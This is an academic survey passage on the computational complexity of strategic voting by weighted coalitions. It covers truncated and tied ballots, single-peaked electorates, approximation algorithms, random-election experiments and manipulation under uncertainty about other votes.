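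With weights 2, 4 and 6, the heaviest member can vote p > b > a while the others name only p, so the weight ranking b over a exceeds the weight ranking a over b by 6. With weights 2, 2 and 8, the heaviest member can vote p > b > a, one of the others can vote p > a > b, and the last can name only p, which gives the same difference. Three members of weight 4 fail because they can only produce differences of 0, 4, 8 or 12. Menon and Larson prove, by a reduction from Partition, that finding two groups with a prescribed difference in weight is NP-complete. They use this problem in their proofs for Copeland, averaging and one case of rounding down.

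Under STV, truncation gives the coalition no new opportunities, as Narodytska and Walsh observed in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014), the first study of the subject. If the coalition can elect x with truncated ballots, it can add x to the end of every ballot that omits x and still elect x. The additions can only give x more votes in later rounds, and x never had the fewest, so the same candidates drop out in the same order. The earlier three-candidate proofs therefore still apply to both constructive and destructive manipulation.

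Under scoring rules, Copeland and maximin, the destructive manipulation test for complete ballots still works when voters may submit truncated ones. No truncated ballot gives x a higher score, or h a lower one, than a complete ranking with x first and h last.

Baldwin's rule is the exception. With complete rankings and three candidates, its destructive problem is easy because the rule never eliminates a candidate who beats both rivals head to head. Truncated fixed votes remove this guarantee. Suppose the fixed votes are h > a > b and h > b > a, with weight 9 each, and two ballots of weight 5 each, one naming only a and the other only b. Rounding up gives h 36 Borda points and a and b 19 each. Even if a coalition of weight 12 ranks h last, h beats each rival by 18 to 17. The coalition can therefore stop h only by eliminating h in the first round, which requires giving a and b at least 18 more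 points each. If the coalition's weights are 2, 4 and 6, half the weight can vote a > b > h and half b > a > h, so a and b both reach 37. Weights 2, 2 and 8 can't be split equally, so either a or b reaches at most 35 and is eliminated first, and h wins the final round.

### Ties and cycles

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra allow ties anywhere on a ballot, as in a > b ~ c > d, where the voter is indifferent between b and c. The averaging method gives b and c 1.5 Borda points each, since they share second and third place. Another method gives each of them 1 point, the score for third place, and another gives each of them 2 points, the score for second place. Rounding down gives each candidate one point for every level below it, so here a gets 2 points and b and c get 1 each.

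Their results cover only the constructive problem. Manipulating Borda becomes easy when tied candidates get the points for the lowest place they share, because every manipulator can put p first and tie all the rivals for last. For Copeland with three candidates, each combination of α and winner model stays in the same complexity class as with complete rankings. Their only example in which ties make manipulation harder involves single-peaked electorates, covered below.

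They also consider voters who judge each pair of candidates separately and may therefore have cyclic preferences, such as a over b, b over c and c over a. The complexity of manipulating three-candidate Copeland again stays the same, but manipulating Llull's rule becomes easy for any number of candidates, in both winner models. In the earlier Llull election where p tied with all three rivals, p could win alone only if those rivals beat one another in a cycle, which neither test coalition could bring about with rankings. With cyclic ballots, every member can support all three results in the cycle, and p wins with 3 points to 2 for each rival.

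With more candidates, the coalition has to choose which rival wins each contest it controls. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra treat this as a network-flow problem, in which one point can flow from a to b if the coalition can turn a's victory over b into a defeat. The coalition succeeds if it can move points until no rival has more points than p, and standard algorithms can check this in polynomial time.

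The destructive problem needs no new theorem for these scoring rules or for Copeland, because even when ballots may contain ties or cycles, the manipulators can't help x more than by ranking it first on all their ballots, or hurt h more than by ranking it last.

### Candidates on a line

In a *single-peaked* electorate, the candidates can be placed on a line, for example from low taxes to high taxes. Each voter has a favourite, the peak, and on each side of it prefers closer candidates to more distant ones. On the line a–p–b, voters can cast only the four rankings that don't put p last: p > a > b, p > b > a, a > p > b and b > p > a. With m candidates, 2<sup>m−1</sup> rankings are single-peaked. In the results below, the line is part of the input and the coalition's ballots must also be single-peaked.

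*The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) showed that constructive manipulation often becomes easy when the electorate is single-peaked. Under veto, only the two candidates at the ends of the line can come last on a ballot. With three or more candidates, at least one has no vetoes, so p can be a winner exactly when no fixed ballot ranks p last. The coalition does not have to balance its vetoes between two rivals.

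On the line a–p–b, the restriction also rules out the fixed votes in the three-candidate Borda reduction, because both ranked p last. Every allowed ballot gives p at least half as many points as a and b get together, so at most one rival can be ahead of p. The whole coalition can rank p first and that rival last. For example, if the fixed votes are a > p > b with weight 10 and b > p > a with weight 5, a has 20 points, p has 15 and b has 10. Either test coalition can vote p > b > a, and p wins with 27 points to a's 20 and b's 16. If p is at an end of the line, only one ballot puts p first, so the coalition has no need to divide its weights between two ballots.

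With the vector (3, 1, 0), second place is worth less than half of first, and both rivals can be ahead of p. Fixed votes a > p > b and b > p > a, each of weight 15, give a and b 45 points each and p 30. A coalition of total weight 6 can raise p to 48, so each rival can gain at most 3 points without overtaking p. The coalition with weights 1, 2 and 3 can tie all three candidates at 48, but the one with weights 1, 1 and 4 cannot. For three candidates, the problem is NP-complete exactly when second place is worth more than last place but less than the average of first and last.

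Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2010), in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, extended this classification to any fixed number of candidates. If the last entry of the vector is 0, the constructive problem is in P in these cases:

- α<sub>2</sub> = 0, which means plurality or a rule under which everybody ties.
- α<sub>2</sub> = … = α<sub>m−1</sub> and α<sub>1</sub> ≤ 2α<sub>2</sub>.
- (α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>)(α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>j</sub>) ≤ (α<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>i+1</sub>)(α<sub>j</sub> − α<sub>j+1</sub>) for all i, j > 1 with i + j ≤ m + 1.

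The problem is NP-complete for all other vectors. When the inequality holds, all the rivals ahead of p are on the same side of p, so the coalition can rank that side last. Borda with four or more candidates violates the inequality for i = 2 and j = 3, where the left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is 1.

Adding candidates can make manipulation computationally easier. *The Shield that Never Was* shows that, under a rule that gives no points to the last three places, manipulation is NP-complete with five candidates but in P with six or more. With five, p's two neighbours can compete for the second approval on the coalition's ballots. With seven or more, a candidate in the middle of the line gets a point from every voter, so p can win only if every fixed ballot also gives p a point.

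The complexity also depends on the position of p. In *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016) show that the problem for the vector (4, 3, 2, 0, 0) is in P if p has two candidates on each side, but NP-complete if p has one on one side and three on the other.

Manipulation becomes easy under Copeland, Llull and maximin when the electorate is single-peaked. The favourite of the weighted median voter beats or ties every other candidate, so the rivals can no longer beat one another in a cycle. Under Llull and maximin, the winners are exactly the candidates who lose to nobody, so the coalition can do no more for its preferred candidate p than rank p first. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra cite a proof by Yang that identical ballots also suffice for Copeland with α < 1.

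### Stopping a candidate on a line

These papers on scoring rules and Copeland treat only the constructive problem, and the earlier destructive theorem does not apply directly. Its test has the coalition rank h last, which single-peaked ballots do not allow if h is in the middle of the line. However, a simple argument shows that the destructive problem is in P for every scoring rule. To check whether a rival x can beat h, it is enough to consider the case where every coalition member casts the permitted ballot that gives x the largest gain over h per unit of weight. That ballot ranks x first, then everybody else on x's side of h, then h, then the candidates beyond h. For Borda with four or more candidates, the constructive and destructive problems therefore still differ in complexity.

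Manipulators may need more weight to succeed when their ballots must be single-peaked. On the line a–h–b, the Borda ballot a > h > b reduces h's lead over a by 1 point per unit of weight, while a > b > h, which is not single-peaked on this line, would reduce it by 2. The m − 1 argument settles the destructive problem for Copeland, Llull and maximin in the unique-winner model.

Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, proved that constructive and destructive manipulation of STV remain NP-hard on single-peaked electorates with three or more candidates. A single reduction covers both problems. In one instance of the reduction, the candidates lie on a line in the order a, b, c, and the fixed votes are b > c > a with weight 17, a > b > c with weight 12 and c > b > a with weight 12. If a or c is eliminated first, b wins. A coalition of total weight 12 can eliminate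 b only by giving a and c 6 each, and then c wins. Electing c and stopping b therefore both require an equal split, which is possible with weights 2, 4 and 6 but not with 2, 2 and 8. The same proof covers plurality with runoff.

### Exceptions to the line

Manipulating veto can become hard again if a few voters' preferences don't fit the line. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, constructive manipulation stays in P if removing at most m − 3 voters makes the electorate single-peaked, and is NP-complete if more exceptions are allowed. Only exceptional voters can veto the m − 2 candidates between the ends of the line, and each can veto only one. With m − 3 such voters, at least one candidate has no vetoes, so p can win only if nobody vetoes p. With three candidates, a single exceptional voter is enough to make the problem hard. In the earlier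 veto reduction, the only exceptional voter is the one whose fixed ballot of weight 5 ranks p last.

Ties can have a similar effect. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2015) accept any tied ballot that can be made single-peaked by breaking its ties. On the line a–p–b, this allows a > p ~ b and b > p ~ a. Suppose each of these fixed ballots has weight 9 and tied candidates get the Borda points for the highest place they share. Then a and b have 27 points each and p has 18. A coalition of total weight 6 can raise p to 30 by ranking it first, but each rival can then gain at most 3 points without overtaking p. Tying a and b for second place would give them 6 each, so the coalition again has to split its weight equally between them. The problem is NP-complete under this scoring rule, and also with averaging or rounding down.

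More surprisingly, *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections* (Menon and Larson, 2015) shows that with truncated ballots, constructive manipulation of elimination by veto is in P for unrestricted electorates but NP-complete for single-peaked ones. In the unrestricted case, every coalition member can simply rank the candidates in the reverse of the desired elimination order, but that ranking may not be single-peaked. On the line p–a–b, a ballot naming only p counts against both a and b, so a can be eliminated first. The coalition would then want to vote p > b > a, which is not single-peaked.

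Faliszewski and colleagues had conjectured that no natural voting rule becomes harder to manipulate when the electorate is single-peaked, though they had complete rankings in mind. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra replied in 2016 that the counterexample depends on a nonstandard definition. The standard definition requires support to decrease strictly on each side of the peak, so a voter can tie two candidates only if they are on opposite sides of it. This excludes a ballot naming only p on the line p–a–b, since that ballot ties a and b. Under the standard definition, ties do not make constructive manipulation harder for scoring rules, Copeland or elimination by veto.

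## How much protection the hardness results give

Conitzer and colleagues call NP-hardness "only a weak guarantee" that a rule is hard to manipulate, because many instances may still be easy. The proofs in earlier sections use weights with many digits and elections in which the coalition has to split its weight exactly, and they assume that the coalition knows all the fixed votes. With smaller weights or a little room for error, most of these problems become easy. But uncertainty about the fixed votes can make easy problems hard.

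### Small weights

A coalition whose weights are small can use *dynamic programming*, as in the earlier method for Partition, to list every total that its members' weights can add up to. The list grows as each member is added. In the earlier veto election, the coalition can elect p exactly when the list includes 6, half the coalition's total weight.

| Members included | Weights 2, 4, 6 | Weights 2, 2, 8 |
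|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| First two | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 4 |
| All three | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 0, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12 |

The method extends to any fixed number of candidates m. The result of an election depends only on the total weight behind each of the m! rankings, so a coalition of total weight W can list the combinations of these totals it can reach. There are at most (W + 1)<sup>m!</sup> of them. If the weights are bounded by a polynomial in the number of voters, so is the length of this list, and constructive and destructive manipulation are both in P for every rule whose winner is easy to compute, including STV. Most rules need a much shorter list. Under Borda with four candidates, a coalition that ranks p first only has to track the points it gives to two of the rivals, which for Warren County's weights means about four million pairs of numbers.

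Small weights do not help as much when the number of candidates is unlimited. Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues proved in *Approximability of Manipulating Elections* that constructive manipulation of veto is then NP-complete even with weights written in tally marks. They reduce from *3-Partition*, the problem of dividing 3k numbers with total kB into k groups that each sum to B. The numbers become the coalition's weights. Candidate p has k rivals, and one fixed ballot of weight B ranks p last, so p can share the victory only if the coalition gives each rival last places of weight exactly B.

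STV is also hard for a single manipulator because of the number of candidates, but that number has to be large before this matters. Conitzer and colleagues give an algorithm that simulates the count and follows both possibilities whenever the manipulator could save the weakest candidate from elimination. A ballot that saves a candidate stays with them until they drop out, which limits the number of branches. With m candidates and n voters, the running time is proportional to (m + n) × 1.62<sup>m</sup>. The exponential factor is about 123 for ten candidates and about 15,000 for twenty.

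### Coalitions that fall just short

For larger weights, some fast methods make mistakes only when the coalition has barely enough weight to succeed. In *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009) studied a greedy procedure in which the members vote one after another, heaviest first. Each member ranks p first and orders the rivals to keep the strongest rival as weak as possible. Under Borda, each member does this by ranking the rivals from lowest current score to highest.

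Suppose the fixed votes give a and b 105 points each and p none, and the coalition has weights 18, 18, 12, 12 and 12. The coalition can elect p by 144 points to 141 if the two heaviest members rank a second and the other three rank b second. The greedy procedure instead alternates between ranking a and b second, so a gains 42 points, b gains 30, and a wins with 147. With one more member of weight 2, the procedure would succeed, giving p 148 points, a 147 and b 137.

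The procedure never reports a success that isn't there. The guarantees for the cases it might miss are as follows.

- *Borda:* If a coalition can elect p, the procedure succeeds once extra members join whose total weight is at least that of the heaviest original member.
- *Maximin:* If a coalition can elect p, the procedure succeeds for a coalition with two copies of every member.

The Borda proof uses a group of strong rivals that the procedure always ranks at the bottom. No other ballots could give this group fewer points, so p can win only if it beats the group's average. The procedure also keeps the group's scores close together, with the leader at most w(m − 2)/2 points above the average, where w is the heaviest coalition member's weight. An extra member of weight w gives p w(m − 1) more points and raises the average by at most w(m − 2)/2, so p overtakes the whole group. For maximin,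 each time two coalition members vote in succession, the strongest rival's score rises by at most the larger of their weights. Doubling the coalition doubles p's gain, while the strongest rival therefore gains at most the original coalition's weight.

Plurality with runoff needs a different procedure. For each possible opponent x, it looks for the lightest set of coalition members who can get x into the second round, and has the other members vote for p. It rounds the weights to save time, with an error margin u that the user chooses. If the coalition can elect p, the procedure finds votes that do so once extra members with a total weight of at least u join. Its running time is polynomial in the number of voters and candidates, the number of digits in the fixed weights, and the heaviest coalition weight divided by u + 1. If u is 1% of the heaviest coalition weight, this ratio is at most 100,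 however many digits the weights have.

This procedure works with any tie-break fixed in advance, so a coalition that wants to stop h can run it once for each rival, as in the m − 1 argument. It also covers STV with three candidates, because STV then elects the same winner. Destructive manipulation of these two rules is NP-complete with three candidates, but the hard instances all lie within a margin that the user can set to a small fraction of one member's weight.

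Such guarantees are harder to obtain for Copeland because extra weight can hurt a coalition. In the earlier four-candidate election, the coalition with weights 1, 2 and 3 made p the only winner by producing a tie between a and b. If a fourth member of weight 1 joins, the total weight is odd, so a and b can no longer tie and p must share the victory. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that allowing members to abstain would remove this obstacle.

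Brelsford and colleagues measure success by how much the coalition improves p's score relative to the strongest rival's. For every fixed scoring vector in which first place earns more than second, they give an algorithm that achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible improvement, for any ε between 0 and 1. The algorithm rounds the weights up to multiples of a suitable number, then applies dynamic programming. It runs in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. So if a coalition can elect p, a fast algorithm finds ballots that elect p once the coalition gains one more member, whose weight is ε times that of the heaviest member, rounded up. For a fixed number of candidates, this guarantee is stronger than the greedy algorithm's for Borda.

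This does not contradict the NP-completeness of manipulating Borda. In the reduction from Partition, p starts 18K − 3 points behind, and an equal split improves p's position by 18K points. The approximation algorithm is certain to detect this success only if ε is below 1/(6K). If K has 100 binary digits, 1/ε is more than 10<sup>30</sup>, so the algorithm is too slow.

The result doesn't cover veto because first and second place earn the same number of points. Brelsford and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, veto has no approximation scheme of this kind when the number of candidates is unlimited. When weights are written in unary (as tally marks), the exact problem is NP-complete, and a close enough approximation would solve it exactly.

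### Random elections and hung elections

These guarantees don't establish how often an election is close enough to the borderline to be hard. Walsh tested this for weighted veto with three candidates in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* In the main experiments, 36 to 196 voters outside the coalition each vetoed a candidate at random. All the weights, including the coalition's, were random numbers up to 256. Walsh generated 10,000 elections for each combination of settings and searched for a winning set of ballots with an efficient program for dividing numbers into two groups.

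The chance that the coalition could elect its candidate rose smoothly with its size. For N outside voters and n coalition members, it was close to

1 − (2/3)e<sup>−n/√N</sup>.

With 100 outside voters, this gives a coalition of ten about a 75% chance of success and a coalition of twenty about 91%. With no coalition, each candidate has a 1/3 chance of winning. The program found the answer almost without searching, even for coalition sizes where success was most uncertain. Neither raising the largest possible weight to 65,536 nor drawing the weights from a normal distribution made a noticeable difference.

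Walsh attributes this to the large gaps that random votes leave between candidates, so that a coalition usually has either far more weight than it needs or too little for any division of its votes to work. By a rough calculation, the chance of a hard election is at most on the order of 1/(√n · 2<sup>n</sup>), so trying all 2<sup>n</sup> divisions in those rare cases would add little to the average time. Walsh stresses that this is a heuristic argument and not a proof.

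Walsh did find hard elections when he built them deliberately. In these "hung" elections, all the outside voters vetoed the coalition's candidate, and the coalition had exactly twice their weight, so to win it had to split its vetoes equally between the other two candidates. The search effort rose sharply when the weights had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members. With much smaller weights, many divisions produce each possible total, so an equal one is easy to find. With much larger weights, an equal division almost never exists.

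Adding one voter with a random veto made hung elections easy again, as long as that voter's weight was similar to those of the coalition members. Hard instances therefore seem to require outside voters who agree almost perfectly. A board with two disciplined blocs might have such agreement, but the blocs' weights would also have to match the coalition's very closely.

### Can a rule be hard to manipulate in most elections?

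A rule designer might hope to find a rule under which hard instances are common. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, proved that this is impossible if most of the elections a coalition can influence have both of these properties:

- The election is weakly monotone, as defined in the section on STV: if x is electable, ranking x first and y last stops y.
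- The coalition can elect either of exactly two candidates.

The proof is a short algorithm. The coalition tries any set of ballots and notes the winner, c. For each other candidate x, it then checks who wins if every member ranks x first and c last. As soon as a candidate other than c wins, the coalition has found both electable candidates and knows what it can achieve, whether its goal is constructive or destructive. This takes at most m runs of the voting rule. If at least 90% of the elections drawn from some distribution have both properties, the algorithm solves at least 90% of them.

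Reductions from Partition produce elections that don't meet these conditions. In the earlier Borda election, the coalition with weights 6, 12 and 18 can elect any of three candidates, a, b or p. The algorithm stops after finding a and b, so it misses that splitting the weight equally would elect p. The destructive reduction for STV violates weak monotonicity instead.

To find out how common the two properties are, Conitzer and Sandholm generated elections in which voters see a "correct" ranking of the candidates through noise. The first experiment had three candidates and one manipulator, and each voter ordered any given pair correctly with probability about 0.6. For all the common rules they tested, the share of manipulable elections with both properties approached 100% as the number of voters grew. With completely random votes, the share still exceeded 70% in large elections. With five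 candidates, the results were similar except for STV, where their test was very cautious and probably missed many cases.

A rule can avoid the theorem's conclusion by sometimes electing candidates who did poorly. For example, it could pick two of the m candidates at random and elect the one the majority prefers. Nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule, but a candidate who beats all the others head to head wins with probability only 2/m.

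### How far random elections can be trusted

The best-known model in this literature is *impartial culture*, in which every voter independently picks one of the m! rankings of the m candidates with equal probability. Critics have long called it unrealistic because real voters influence one another and some candidates are more popular than others. Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that other distributions might give different results from those in their experiments, but add that a rule's designer cannot control how people vote.

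Procaccia and Rosenschein tried to avoid having to choose a realistic model by defining *junta distributions*, which concentrate on instances that should be especially hard. They proved that the greedy procedure usually succeeds on such a distribution for every scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates, and argued that it should therefore also do well on ordinary elections. But nobody has shown that success on junta distributions carries over to other distributions. Zuckerman and colleagues cite work by Erdélyi and others showing that the same idea fails to identify the hard distributions for a standard problem in logic. Brelsford and colleagues therefore consider approximation guarantees, which hold for every election, stronger evidence. A method that usually works could still fail on the elections that occur in practice.

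### How often a coalition can succeed

A coalition also needs enough votes to affect the result, however good its algorithm is. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, proved that if N voters choose their rankings independently from the same distribution, the number of votes needed for a constructive or destructive goal is almost always zero, on the order of √N, on the order of N, or infinite because the goal is impossible. The square root appears because chance differences between equally popular candidates grow in proportion to √N. With 10,000 voters, these differences are typically around 100 votes. If one candidate is more popular, the lead grows in proportion to N.

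A smaller coalition can still succeed when the result happens to be unusually close. According to Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, the chance that some coalition of at most B voters can change the winner under impartial culture is of the order of

min(B/√N, 1)

for a fixed number of candidates. This holds for scoring rules, STV, Copeland, maximin, Schulze's rule and ranked pairs. The order is the same whether the coalition members only have to be able to change the winner or must also all prefer the new one. Since the theorem leaves the constant factors open, it does not rank these rules by how well they resist coalitions.

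Changing the winner means stopping the candidate who would otherwise win, so this result describes a destructive goal. A demanding constructive goal succeeds much less often. Xia also considered coalitions that want the last-placed candidate to win and whose members all prefer that candidate to the current winner. For every scoring rule except veto, the chance is of the order of

min(B/√N, 1)<sup>m−1</sup>,

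provided that B is at least some constant. All m candidates then have to be within the coalition's reach, and each of the m − 1 gaps between them contributes a factor of B/√N. With 10,000 voters, five candidates and a coalition of ten, the ratio B/√N is 0.1 and its fourth power is 0.0001. (The actual probabilities also depend on the constant factors.) Under veto, this kind of manipulation is impossible.

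Xia's theorems apply only to voters of equal weight, but they cover more than impartial culture. An adversary may choose a different distribution for each voter from a given set, as long as some mixture of the distributions in the set is uniform. If the adversary can also alter a fixed percentage of the votes after the draw, the chance of a successful manipulation no longer shrinks as the electorate grows, even for a single manipulator.

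### When the other votes are uncertain

Real manipulators seldom know exactly how everybody else will vote. Conitzer and colleagues proved that this uncertainty can make manipulation hard even for a single voter. Their proof replaces the members of a coalition with voters whose ballots are unknown. It works as follows in the veto election with fixed weight 5 against p.

1. Keep the fixed ballot, but let three voters with the coalition's weights choose their rankings at random, each of the six being equally likely. With weights 2, 4 and 6, p wins if the first two veto one rival and the third vetoes the other, which has a probability of 2/27. With weights 2, 2 and 8, p never wins. Deciding whether p's chance is above 0 therefore answers the coalition's question.
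2. Add a single manipulator of weight 1, and double all the other weights so that this voter cannot affect the result. The fixed ballot now has weight 10, and the random voters have weights 4, 8 and 12, or 4, 4 and 16.
3. Replace each voter of weight w with w voters of weight 1 who always cast identical ballots. The manipulator is now one ordinary voter among many, and asks whether any ballot gives p a chance above 0.

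The same steps work for Borda, STV and plurality with runoff with three candidates, and for maximin with four. For each of these rules, it is NP-hard for a single voter to decide whether p's chance of winning can exceed a given threshold. Copeland with four candidates needs a slightly different argument, because its reduction relies on ties.

The last step assumes that the description of the uncertain votes allows for perfectly correlated voters and that it is concise, giving each group's behaviour once and its size in binary. If the input listed every voter separately, a group of 2<sup>100</sup> voters would make it impossibly long. If all voters are independent and have weight 1, and the number of candidates is fixed, dynamic programming can calculate p's chance exactly by attaching a probability to each combination of totals.

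Conitzer and colleagues note that their results also hold for destructive goals, which applies directly to STV and plurality with runoff. Uncertainty also makes the destructive goal hard under veto, even though a coalition that knows the votes can solve that problem quickly. In the example, the three groups have 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, so p's chance is either 0 or at least 1/216. To tell whether p's chance can be below 1/216, a voter who wants p to lose has to find out whether the groups' sizes can be split equally. The same argument applies to Borda and maximin. For these three rules, the two goals differ in difficulty only when the other votes are known.

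Under *approval voting*, only the version with uncertain votes is hard. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A coalition that knows the fixed votes can approve only p if it wants p to win, or everyone except h if it wants h to lose. Now suppose p has 7 certain approvals, and three voters with weights 2, 4 and 6 each approve either a or b with equal probability. Then p wins only if a and b get 6 each, which happens with probability 1/4. With weights 2, 2 and 8, one rival always gets at least 8, so p never wins. Calculating p's chance therefore again requires solving Partition. Since each voter here supports just one candidate, the example also works for plurality, the easiest rule to manipulate when the votes are known.

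In all these examples, the hard part is calculating the chance of success, which a manipulator may not need to know. Under approval voting, for example, approving only p is the best way to help p whatever the others do. Conitzer and colleagues reply that the calculation matters to voters with more complicated preferences. Suppose a voter values p's victory at 1, a's at 0.4 and anyone else's at 0. One ballot makes a certain to win, and another gives p some chance but otherwise elects a candidate worth nothing to the voter. The second ballot is better only if p's chance is above 0.4. They sketch how such a choice could arise under STV, where one ballot may keep a third candidate in the race just long enough to guarantee a's victory.
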